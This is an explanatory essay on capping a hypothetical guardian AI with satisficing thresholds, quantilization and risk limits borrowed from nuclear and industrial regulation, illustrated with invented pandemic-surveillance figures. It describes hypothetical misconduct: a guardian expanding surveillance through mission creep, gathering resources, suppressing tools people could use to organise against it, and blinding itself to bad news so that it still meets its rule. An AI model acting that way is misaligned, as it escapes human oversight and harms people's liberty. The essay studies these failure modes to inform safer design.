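# Satisficing thresholds and quantilization as limits on a guardian AI

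## What is a guardian AI, and why might it need a cap?

A guardian AI is a highly capable AI whose only job is to prevent catastrophes, and which otherwise leaves people alone. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from writers who expect advanced technology, including AI, to let small groups kill large numbers of people, and who doubt that governments will keep up. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, defines a risk as catastrophic if it might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and as existential if it threatens human extinction.

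A guardian AI's job has no natural end, because some risk always remains and the guardian can usually do more to reduce it. Its builders could address this problem by setting a level of risk at which it stops, or by having it sample from the actions people would take in its place instead of picking the most effective measure it can find.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known nickname for a guardian AI, "AI Nanny", comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes a machine that would hold back the Singularity, the point at which intelligence far beyond human level starts to change the world in ways nobody can foresee. The Nanny would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle the whole range of problems people handle. It would be smarter than humans, but only by about as much as humans are smarter than apes.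 It would have access to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and in physical space. It would also control a massive force of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems.

Its programmers would also build in a set of goals. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against raising its own intelligence quickly. It would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which makes its job much wider than a pure guardian's. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would be strongly disinclined to do anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance,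 and it would keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested it was misreading its instructions.

Goertzel chose the nanny metaphor deliberately, because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. A year later, in the journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a Nanny that stays and prevents the Singularity permanently. The idea of a single machine keeping order is older. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described a "Sysop", an underlying operating system for the whole Solar System that would intervene when somebody tried to coerce or abuse another mind and otherwise stay out of sight.

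Goertzel calls his own proposal odious, in the way that government is odious, but argues for it from five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. As technology advances, people can do more damage with less money and less intelligence. Human institutions will find it increasingly hard to monitor what everyone is building. A Nanny is much easier to make than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, a permanent ban on new technology would be bad even if someone could enforce it.

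Other writers contest at least two of these premises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with much the same purpose but no guardian. States would halt AI development before systems could automate AI research, and would find and monitor the chips that such work needs. If such a treaty could hold, the first premise would be false for AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a Nanny is easier to build. According to the GreaterWrong entry on the proposal, they held that a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that dependably acts for human good. *Narrow AI Nanny* similarly objects that Goertzel's machine is still a superintelligence and hard to control, and looks for a simpler AI to run the surveillance.

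All of that is about whether anyone should or could build a guardian. The question of a cap comes up even if the builders succeed and the machine has exactly the goals they wrote down, because it concerns how much the machine will do.

### Mission creep

Some fear that the Nanny would make itself a dictator. Goertzel replied that power corrupts because of human psychology, not because of a law of intelligent systems. He argued that an AI whose architecture inclines it towards certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. Even if he is right, mission creep is still a problem, because a guardian's control can grow beyond what those who set it up intended without any change of goal. An instruction to prevent man-made plagues covers the laboratory that could make the virus. The same instruction also covers the laboratory's suppliers, the students who might work there one day, and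 the private messages in which two of those students might form a plan.

One of the Nanny's mandates is to prevent technologies that threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This covers strong encryption, which blocks surveillance, and a rival AI of any strength. On a strict reading, it also covers any tool people might use to organise against the Nanny.

Researchers disagree about whether a guardian would gather power by default. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources. Goertzel takes this to be mainly an evolutionary argument about a machine that competes with others of similar strength, and points out that the Nanny would have no such competitors. But Sotala and Yampolskiy report a version, from Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that doesn't depend on competitors. It rests on the ordinary microeconomic point that extra resources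 help in the pursuit of nearly any set of goals. A guardian with more sensors and robots will prevent more catastrophes even if it has no rivals, and this version of the argument seems stronger when the goal is that something should never happen anywhere.

Goertzel's list does include limits on the guardian. The inhibition against results that a strong majority would oppose applies directly to creep, and would probably rule out a sudden leap to watching everyone. It is less effective against small steps, each of which most people might accept in the weeks after a near miss, and even less effective against measures that fall on an unpopular minority. It also relies on the guardian's own forecast of what people would oppose. The 200-year limit restricts how long the Nanny rules, but not how much it controls during that time. Goertzel suggests that people might launch it again for another couple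 of hundred years if the hard problems are still unsolved when the term ends. He answers only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might spot a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

### Three ways to choose an action

How far a guardian goes depends on its decision rule. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is the probabilities with which some trusted source (usually people) would take each possible action. It ranks those actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, q.

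Suppose a traveller cares only about catching her plane. Her utility function is 1 if she catches it and 0 if she misses it, so the expected utility of leaving home at a given time is her chance of making the flight. Say that chance is 90% if she leaves two hours ahead, 97% at three hours, 99.5% at five, and 99.9% if she goes the evening before and sleeps in the terminal.

If she is a maximizer, she sleeps in the terminal, and if two nights there would raise her odds to 99.95%, she sleeps there twice. If she is a satisficer with a threshold of 95%, leaving three hours ahead is good enough, but so is sleeping in the terminal, and the bare rule gives her no reason to prefer the milder plan. If she is a quantilizer with q set at one tenth, she looks at when people normally leave for this flight and picks at random from the tenth of departures with the best odds, which are the earliest ones.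 That tenth includes sleeping in the terminal, but if one traveller in 1,000 does that, she will do it only one time in 100.

She picks at random from that tenth instead of taking the best plan in it because the plan that scores highest may be bad in some way the score does not measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, but we can't assume the same of the apple that ranks as most extreme on some imperfect measure.

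The traveller's lost sleep is a harm that her utility function leaves out. A maximizer will accept any amount of such harm for the smallest gain in what it does count. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, gives the standard, higher-stakes example of a maximizer that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. The summary also presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. For a guardian, the two are better kept separate, because a satisficer is limited by the result it must reach and a quantilizer by how it chooses an action.

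### A guardian with four levels of control

In this example, a guardian AI's only job is to prevent a man-made pandemic that would kill all 8 billion people. It can choose among four levels of control. At each higher level, it monitors more people and leaves less residual risk, which is the probability of catastrophe that remains after it has acted. The example and all its numbers are invented.

| Level | Share of people it monitors | People it monitors | Residual risk per year | Expected deaths per year |
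|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 80,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 2 | 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 800 million | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| 4 | 100% | 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 |

The last column is the residual risk times 8 billion. It is an average and doesn't predict the deaths in any particular year, since all of them would come in the one year the pandemic happened, when it would kill everyone.

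At level 1 the guardian might watch the people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. At level 4 it watches everyone, all the time. A maximizer whose utility function counts only expected deaths chooses level 4, which has the fewest, at 8,000 a year. It would also go further if it could. Suppose someone invents an implant that reads intentions, and fitting it to everyone would bring the yearly risk down to 1 in 10 million. The guardian would fit the implants, because doing so averts another 7,200 expected deaths a year.

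In moving from level 1 to level 2, the guardian monitors about 1.1 additional people for every expected death it averts each year. That number rises to 1,100 from level 2 to level 3, and to 100,000 from level 3 to level 4. A guardian that maximizes safety does not take these numbers into account.

The upward pull has some justification, however. Even the last step averts 72,000 expected deaths a year, and small yearly risks accumulate. Stopping at level 1 means accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. Since the later measures do have value, the case for a cap has to be that their burdens on people outweigh their benefits, or that nobody should hold that much control regardless of the benefits.

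One alternative to a cap is to keep the maximizer but include the harm of surveillance in its utility function. In the example, this does stop it from escalating. Suppose the guardian counts a year of monitoring one person as some fraction of a death. If that fraction is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,100, the maximizer settles at level 3. Above 1 in 1,100 it settles at level 2, and it stays at level 1 only if the fraction is more than nine tenths.

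But somebody has to choose the fraction, and plausible choices differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Worse, the guardian will favour whatever the function doesn't penalize. If the function penalizes monitoring but not locking people in their homes, the guardian will lock people in their homes. The builders can add penalties for confinement, sedation and censorship, but they must think of every such measure before the guardian finds it. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that anyone can write human values into a machine's goals that precisely, and they note that a machine could cause disaster through indifference, without any malice. A cap is attractive because it might still limit the guardian when the list of penalties is incomplete.

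### Where a cap could go

Builders could cap the guardian's result by setting a threshold, the level of residual risk at which it stops adding measures. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, the four-level guardian stops at level 2. This is an outcome cap, the kind of limit a satisficer uses.

Designers could leave the result uncapped and change how the guardian chooses. It would then act as a quantilizer, with a base distribution taken from, say, what public health officials would do in its position. If officials hardly ever put a whole population under surveillance, the guardian will seldom do so either, even though that option scores best.

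Or they could limit the means. A rule that the guardian may never monitor more than 0.1% of people is a means budget, and it applies whatever the risk.

These limits may all lead to the same level of monitoring in a quiet year, but they differ when the danger grows. Suppose a new technique makes the virus easier to produce and raises the risk at every level tenfold, so that level 2 now leaves a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. Under the threshold, the guardian must move to level 3 and monitor 800 million people instead of 8 million, even though its instructions haven't changed. Under the means budget, it stays at level 2, and humanity lives with the higher risk. The quantilizer's choice depends on how the officials would respond to the news.

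## Does an acceptable-risk threshold tell a guardian when to stop?

The idea that a decision-maker can stop at "good enough" comes from Herbert Simon, who was trying to describe how people make decisions. Economists of his day assumed that a rational person knows every option, can predict where each one leads, and picks the best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) instead describes a person who has a standard of what is acceptable, called the aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it.

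In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory. Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and that the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This was his answer to the possible objection that any rational seller would still prefer the larger offer. Settling for a good option also greatly reduces the work of choosing. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in chess allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he looked only for a clearly good move in two real positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

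Simon's chooser stops early because its knowledge and computing power are limited. A guardian's builders would want it to stop for the sake of the people it governs, even when it can see a further measure that would work. They would also have to change Simon's rule. In one version, the chooser looks for an option whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. No measure open to a guardian removes every chance of catastrophe, so "good enough" has to be defined by a probability.

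### Three readings of "good enough"

Suppose the builders of the four-level pandemic guardian want it to stop at a residual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. They could turn this goal into a decision rule in at least three ways.

A guardian could follow a rule that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold. If a year without a catastrophe has a utility of 1 and a year with one has a utility of 0, expected utility is one minus the residual risk, and the threshold is 0.999. Level 1 control just reaches this threshold, and the three higher levels exceed it, so a guardian with this rule can stop at level 1.

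They could instead cap utility and have the guardian maximize the expected capped utility, hoping that it will stop once it has nothing more to gain. Let utility be the number of people alive at the end of the year, capped at 4 billion. In the example, the pandemic either kills everyone or doesn't happen, so utility is either zero or 4 billion. Level 1 then has an expected utility of 3.996 billion, and level 4 has 3.999996 billion. The cap halves every expected utility but leaves their order unchanged, so the guardian still goes to level 4.

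Or they could have it maximize the probability of success. If success means a year without a catastrophe, level 4 is again the best choice, at 0.999999 against 0.999. If success means that the true risk is no higher than 1 in 1,000, it doesn't matter how far below that figure the risk lies. But the guardian still has a reason to add every possible check or margin of safety, because each one makes it a little surer that the risk is low enough.

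People often confuse these rules. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an AI that accepts any plan expected to make at least nine paperclips. One commenter pointed out that such an AI would accept a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An AI that maximizes the expected number of paperclips, but gives no value to any beyond nine, would reject that gamble and make nine. Capping utility therefore removes the incentive to take such gambles, but it doesn't prevent endless effort. Armstrong's post notes that an AI with a bounded utility function may obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

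### The AI that keeps checking

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the general argument using an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. As quoted in John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, since its only evidence is what it perceives, and perception can be wrong. So after the millionth paperclip it makes more, in case some are missing. If the goal is exactly a million, it counts them repeatedly, inspects each one for defects, and builds ever larger computers to check its own reasoning for mistakes. Accepting a range of numbers doesn't help, because the AI can never be certain that the total is inside the range. Nothing else has any value to it, so continuing always scores at least slightly higher than stopping.

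Danaher admits he does not know what to make of an argument that rests on so many remote possibilities. But a guardian that trusts its own memories still has a reason to keep going, because even at level 4 there is an ordinary 1 in a million chance every year that somebody releases the virus.

A deadline would help restrain the paperclip AI. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, suggests that large investments in infrastructure would be less worthwhile for an AI with a short time horizon and goals that need few resources. If the AI has to deliver its paperclips by five o'clock, it gains nothing from a computer that takes until midnight to build. A guardian's job has no end date. The builders could give it a new one-year goal every January, but it would then neglect slow defences such as vaccine research. If it maximized the probability of success, it would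 also still spend the year at level 4.

The risk of resistance might also restrain a guardian while people can still defeat it. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that a satisficer might prefer making modest demands to taking over the world, because a takeover would provoke opposition and might fail. The risk of failure would be smaller for a guardian with an army of robots.

Of the three rules, only accepting any action that reaches the level lets the guardian stop short of the maximum. Where it stops depends on several things that a figure like "1 in 1,000" alone does not specify.

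### Per year or per century?

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period. The table shows the risk of catastrophe that remains at each level of control over three periods, if the yearly risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others.

| Level | People it monitors | Risk per year | Risk per century | Risk per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
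| 2 | 8 million | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3 | 800 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 8 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) per year, the guardian can stop at level 1. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 per century, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 100,000, so the guardian must go to level 3. This change multiplies the number of people it monitors by 10,000. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 per 10,000 years, the yearly risk has to be about 1 in 10 million, which the guardian can't reach without the intention-reading implants.

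The century's start date also matters. Suppose the guardian must keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 for the century that ends in 2100, and that each January it calculates the risk for the years that remain. With ten years left, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough, so the guardian drops to level 2. In the last year it drops to level 1. On the first day of the new century it returns to level 3 and starts watching 800 million people again. Each decision meets the threshold when the guardian makes it, yet the risk over the whole century is about 0.28%, nearly three times what the builders meant to allow. A rolling threshold, which always covers the next hundred years, avoids this cycle but keeps the guardian at level 3 permanently.

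There is no natural period over which to set an acceptable-risk threshold. Elected governments tend to think in years, while people who care about distant generations think in millennia. Regulators of hazardous industries usually set limits per year, but a limit that suits one dam or reactor may not suit the survival of humanity.

### Thresholds below the margin of error

A guardian estimates the residual risk using a threat model, its account of how a catastrophe could happen, and that model may be wrong. Suppose the guardian's threshold is 1 in 100,000 a year, and it puts the chance of a fatal error in the model at 1 in 10,000 a year. A fatal error here means that a pandemic arrives by a route the guardian never considered and none of its measures stops it.

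Level 3 would meet this threshold if there were no possibility of error. With that possibility included, the total risk is about 1 in 9,100 at level 3, 1 in 9,900 at level 4, and 1 in 9,990 with the implants. Even if the guardian monitors another 7.2 billion people and then reads their intentions, the total will never fall below 1 in 10,000.

The effect is smaller if fewer errors lead to catastrophe. If only one in twenty did, level 4 would meet the threshold but level 3 would not. The guardian's doubts about its own model would still add 7.2 billion people to the number it monitors.

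The rule "accept any action that reaches the level" doesn't cover the case where no action does. Simon noticed this gap and described two responses. The chooser can lower its aspiration level, as a seller does when nobody offers the asking price, or it can consider more options. Simon observed that more persistent choosers rely more on the second response. A guardian that may not relax its own threshold is about as persistent as a chooser can be, and it can only look for further measures. If it falls back on getting as close to the threshold as possible, it will choose exactly what a maximizer would.

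*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives a small formal example of this restlessness. An agent chooses among options with unknown reward rates, like a row of slot machines, and looks for one that meets a target rate. It values each option by how far the option's average reward is above or below the target, multiplied by the share of past tries that went to that option. While every option falls short, the agent favors those it has tried least, and if none can reach the target, it never settles on one. In simulations, the agent lost less reward when it adjusted the target in light of evidence. A guardian's least-tried measures are likely to be ones that no government has ever used, and trying them, unlike trying a slot machine, could do harm.

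Letting the guardian adjust its threshold would end the escalation, but the guardian would then control the number meant to limit it. The builders could instead apply the threshold only to the threats in the guardian's model and leave the unmodelled ones to people. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the guardian would then stop at level 3. This seems the better choice, though the builders would have to admit that the threshold does not cover the whole danger.

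If the threshold does cover model error, a guardian that wrongly treats its model as perfect stops at level 3, while one that allows for errors in its model keeps escalating. The second guardian can reduce its uncertainty by studying threats more closely. This is useful up to a point, but eventually the guardian behaves like Bostrom's AI, building larger computers to check its own reasoning.

Some of the trouble comes from using a precise probability for events that have never happened. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk but can be highly effective under uncertainty. A guardian faces uncertainty because it has few reliable probabilities, but a threshold of 1 in 100,000 requires it to act as if it had them.

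### Choosing among sufficient actions

Even an attainable threshold doesn't determine which of the sufficient actions to take. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 a year, the guardian could go straight to level 4 without breaking any rule, just as the traveller could meet her threshold by sleeping in the terminal. Simon's seller avoids this problem because buyers turn up in some order and the seller accepts the first good offer. A guardian generates its own options, in an order that its builders may be unable to predict. Bostrom makes this objection to an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. As IEET relates, nothing guarantees that the AI will reach 95% in a way people would find sensible, and the first plan it considers could be the most extreme one.

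One remedy is to replace the floor with a band. A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed an AI that gets full utility only if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, so that overshooting counts as failure. But a band on the result a guardian achieves can require it to increase the risk. Suppose it must keep the yearly risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 1,000, which rules out the three higher levels. If scientists then develop a vaccine that cuts the risk at level 1 to 1 in 5,000, the guardian will have to make the world more dangerous to return the risk to the band.

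The builders could tell the guardian to choose the least burdensome action that meets the threshold. In the example, this is level 1, because it monitors the fewest people. The builders have to specify less than they would for a full utility function, since the guardian never has to trade burdens against deaths. But the rule makes the guardian a maximizer on a second scale and, as with a list of penalties, the guardian will favour any burden the builders forgot to count.

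*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that doesn't maximize any measure. The user gives it a set of acceptable results on several measures, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro each. At every step, the agent finds a mixture of actions whose average result falls in the acceptable set, acts, and sets a suitable target for the next step. Many mixtures usually qualify, so the agent can choose among them using separate safety criteria that favour conservative behaviour.

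For the pandemic guardian, the acceptable set might be a yearly risk of at most 1 in 1,000 and at most a million people monitored. Only level 1 meets both conditions on its own. But the method guarantees only that the averages stay within the limits. A guardian that monitored all 8 billion people with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and otherwise stayed at level 1, would monitor about 880,000 people on average, which is within the limit. The safety criteria would have to exclude that policy. The method also assumes that the agent has a complete model of a finite world and always knows what state it is in, and a guardian's situation is far from that.

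### Meeting the threshold by not looking

The builders may also want the guardian's success to last, and so add a rule that its estimate of the risk must never rise above the threshold. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reply warns that an AI with this rule would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it was satisfied, because its estimate can't get worse if no new information arrives.

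Suppose the guardian is at level 1 and estimates the risk at exactly 1 in 1,000. It could survey a new type of gene-synthesis machine, which has a 10% chance of raising its estimate to 5.5 in 1,000 and a 90% chance of lowering it to 0.5 in 1,000. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 1 in 1,000, as it should be for any consistent reasoner. But the survey has a 10% chance of making the guardian break the rule, a risk it avoids by skipping the survey. So it skips the survey, even though the survey might have revealed a danger in time to act.

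A guardian has reason to blind itself in fewer cases than a paperclip AI does, because a guardian's work is never done. If it turned off all its sensors, it would know that it could no longer stop a plot, and its estimate of the risk would rise at once. It gains only by avoiding bad news that it can't easily act on, which often includes news about flaws in its own threat model. Builders can reduce the problem by fixing in advance what the guardian must investigate, and by having someone else make the risk estimate that is checked against the threshold. A slight difference in how the threshold is worded determines whether a guardian keeps checking forever or avoids finding out about risks.

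### The case for near-zero risk

Some writers would object to stopping at level 1. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that, for the sake of all the generations that could still live, humanity should aim for existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. Humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years at a constant yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and about a million years at 1 in a million. On this view, moving from level 1 to level 4 adds roughly 999,000 years to humanity's expected future, and the discomfort of being watched is small by comparison.

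Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. One of the balls may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that finds it. His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. If anyone could build a device that kills billions, and one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be 8,000 such people, and a guardian that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Only something close to universal surveillance would be enough there, and Bostrom describes a version in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones.

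These arguments are strong against a threshold as loose as 1 in 1,000 a year, but weaker as a case for the highest level of control. Ord counts a permanent, inescapable tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so the total risk should include the danger from the guardian's own power. If universal surveillance carried a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ending in such a tyranny, and level 3 carried a 1 in a million chance, level 3 would be much safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and a guardian may be badly placed to estimate them because it would have to treat itself as one of the threats.

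Bostrom's argument is only about what might be necessary after someone invents a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A threshold already makes the guardian escalate when the danger rises. Justifying surveillance tags for everyone beforehand would require the further claim that there will be no time to react, which is plausible for some technologies but not for others.

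Existential security doesn't require a tiny risk today. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 this century and halves in every later century, the total over all future time stays below 1 in 500. Such a target is a schedule for reducing risk, and later generations could meet it with better vaccines or wiser institutions as well as with more surveillance. But they would have to keep reducing the risk, and a cautious person may not want to rely on that.

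A schedule that keeps lowering the permitted risk eventually sets it below the guardian's chance of being wrong about the world, and a near-zero threshold does so immediately. If the threshold covers that chance too, the guardian will keep adding measures without ever meeting the threshold.

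## What can nuclear and industrial safety teach about setting the threshold?

The operator of a nuclear power station can always add another valve, filter or wall, but no number of them makes an accident impossible, so regulators have had to decide how much safety is enough. The British and American systems both combine an upper limit on risk with a rule about cost that determines how far below the limit an operator must go.

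### Britain's three bands

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, traces Britain's system for judging tolerable risk to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, publish guidelines on tolerable risks from nuclear power. HSE did so, and in 2001 extended the approach to all industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts every risk into one of three bands.

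| Band | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or, with rare exceptions, stop the activity, whatever its benefits |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Take any further reasonably practicable measures, though inspectors rarely press for them |

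The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE sets a stricter limit for the public because other people impose the risk on them. It chose 1 in a million as the lower boundary because this is very small compared with the ordinary risk of dying, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, the yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Most decisions therefore depend on the rule for the middle band. HSE also describes the limits as guidelines and notes that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war.

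### Gross disproportion

The safety standard "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) takes its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a personal-injury claim that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground road that miners travelled, unless an owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner is excused only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

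The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to stop adding safety measures. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a firm adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under the *Edwards* test, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, the firm may have to adopt a measure even if the costs exceed the benefits, as long as the excess isn't gross. HSE gives no formula for "gross", but it accepts a larger excess when the risk is larger. Fingleton reports that in nuclear practice, a firm can reject a measure once its cost reaches about 10 times the benefit for a plant at the upper limit, or about equals the benefit for a plant at the broadly acceptable level.

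Suppose an explosion at a plant would kill 20 people who live nearby. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 a year, which puts each of the 20 exactly at the limit for the public. A stronger wall would halve that chance for the 25 years the plant will run, which would prevent 20 × 1/20,000 × 25 = 0.025 expected deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the wall is worth £25,000. If the operator weighed cost directly against benefit, it would build the wall only if it cost less than that. With a factor of 10, the operator must build the wall if it costs up to £250,000.

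If the chance of an explosion had been 1 in a million a year, the wall would have averted 0.00025 expected deaths, worth £250. With a factor of 1, the operator could refuse to spend more than that. A risk 100 times smaller reduces the required spending by a factor of 1,000, because both the benefit and the bias towards safety shrink. The rule therefore lets an operator stop while some risk remains.

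Whether a safety measure's cost is proportionate depends heavily on the probability of the accident, which HSE's own examples tend to leave out. HSE says that spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but that spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Yet if that explosion had a 1 in a million chance each year for 25 years, preventing it would be worth only £3,750. A guardian AI would constantly face threats like this, with terrible outcomes and small probabilities that nobody can measure well.

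### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals by comparison with everyday dangers. Under its 1986 policy statement, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby. For an average person near the plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. The chance of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Based on the NRC staff's usual figures, these limits are about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer.

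Nobody can observe risks that small, so analysts have to calculate them by modeling how the weather would spread a radioactive release, how an evacuation would go, and what the medical effects would be. The NRC's staff therefore also use core-damage frequency, which is how often they expect a reactor's fuel to overheat and be severely damaged. Their benchmark is once in 10,000 years for each reactor. Core damage does not always lead to a disaster. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

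A guardian's builders could use a similar stand-in, such as the number of laboratories able to make the virus. Outsiders could check this number much more easily than the odds of extinction. But the guardian might then close laboratories while leaving another route to the virus open.

A benchmark for each reactor also doesn't limit the total risk across all reactors. A hundred reactors that just meet it would together have about one core-damage accident a century, and a thousand would have about one a decade. The same problem would arise if a guardian had a separate threshold for each threat. With 20 independent threats, each held to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the total yearly risk would be about 2%.

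The NRC treats its safety goals as aims, separate from the legal minimum of "adequate protection" of the public, which it must ensure regardless of cost. To demand more of an existing plant, it generally must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The British structure is similar, but there the operator must show why it should not have to do more.

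### Who prices the lost liberty?

In the four-level example, the pandemic would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk of death equals the residual risk. By HSE's bands for the public, level 1 is ten times over the limit, level 2 is exactly at it, level 3 is in the tolerable band, and level 4 just reaches the broadly acceptable boundary. The American goal for prompt deaths is stricter. Even level 4, at 1 in a million, is twice the permitted risk, so the guardian would need the intention-reading implants. The American goal also depends on the risk from other accidents, so if the guardian halved the deaths from all of those, the permitted risk of a pandemic would halve as well.

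HSE has another criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if its probability is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure reflects the risk that ministers once judged just tolerable at Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people is 1 in 800 billion a year, which no guardian could reach or verify. HSE intends the criterion only for major industrial sites and doubts that it is suitable even for dam failures. Still, anyone who borrows a threshold from industry must choose whether to limit the risk to each person, which allows level 2, or the size of the disaster, which allows nothing.

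If the builders choose the limit on individual risk, the cost rule determines how far beyond level 2 the guardian goes. The table shows each step's yearly benefit per additional person monitored, with each averted death valued at £1 million, HSE's figure from 2001.

| Step | Expected deaths averted per year | Value | Additional people monitored | Value per additional person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
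| Level 1 to 2 | 7.2 million | £7.2 trillion | 7.92 million | £909,000 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 720,000 | £720 billion | 792 million | £909 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 72,000 | £72 billion | 7.2 billion | £10 |

The guardian now needs a price for watching one person for a year. At level 2 the risk is at the upper limit, so with a factor of 10 the guardian must move to level 3 unless the price is above about £9,090. The factor would be smaller at level 3. With a factor of 3, for example, the guardian must move to level 4 unless the price is above £30.

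An accountant who counts only cameras and electricity might put the price at £5 a year, which would take the guardian to level 4. A survey of people who have never lived under close surveillance might give £200, which would limit it to level 3. Someone who grew up with a secret police might say £20,000, which would limit it to level 2. The rule and the danger are the same in all three cases, but the number of people monitored ranges from 8 million to 8 billion.

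HSE counts some non-financial losses, such as lost convenience and reduced choice for consumers, but its guidance gives no monetary value for liberty. An average value would also hide large differences between people, since a journalist or a dissident loses more from being watched than most people do. And watching the last 10% of the population may do much more harm than watching the first 10%, because nobody could then organise unobserved.

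Fingleton argues that the government, not the regulators, should define tolerable risk, because this is a judgement about what society values. For the same reason, the guardian shouldn't decide how much weight to give liberty against reducing risk. But a government may want the information that surveillance produces, and so favour giving liberty little weight.

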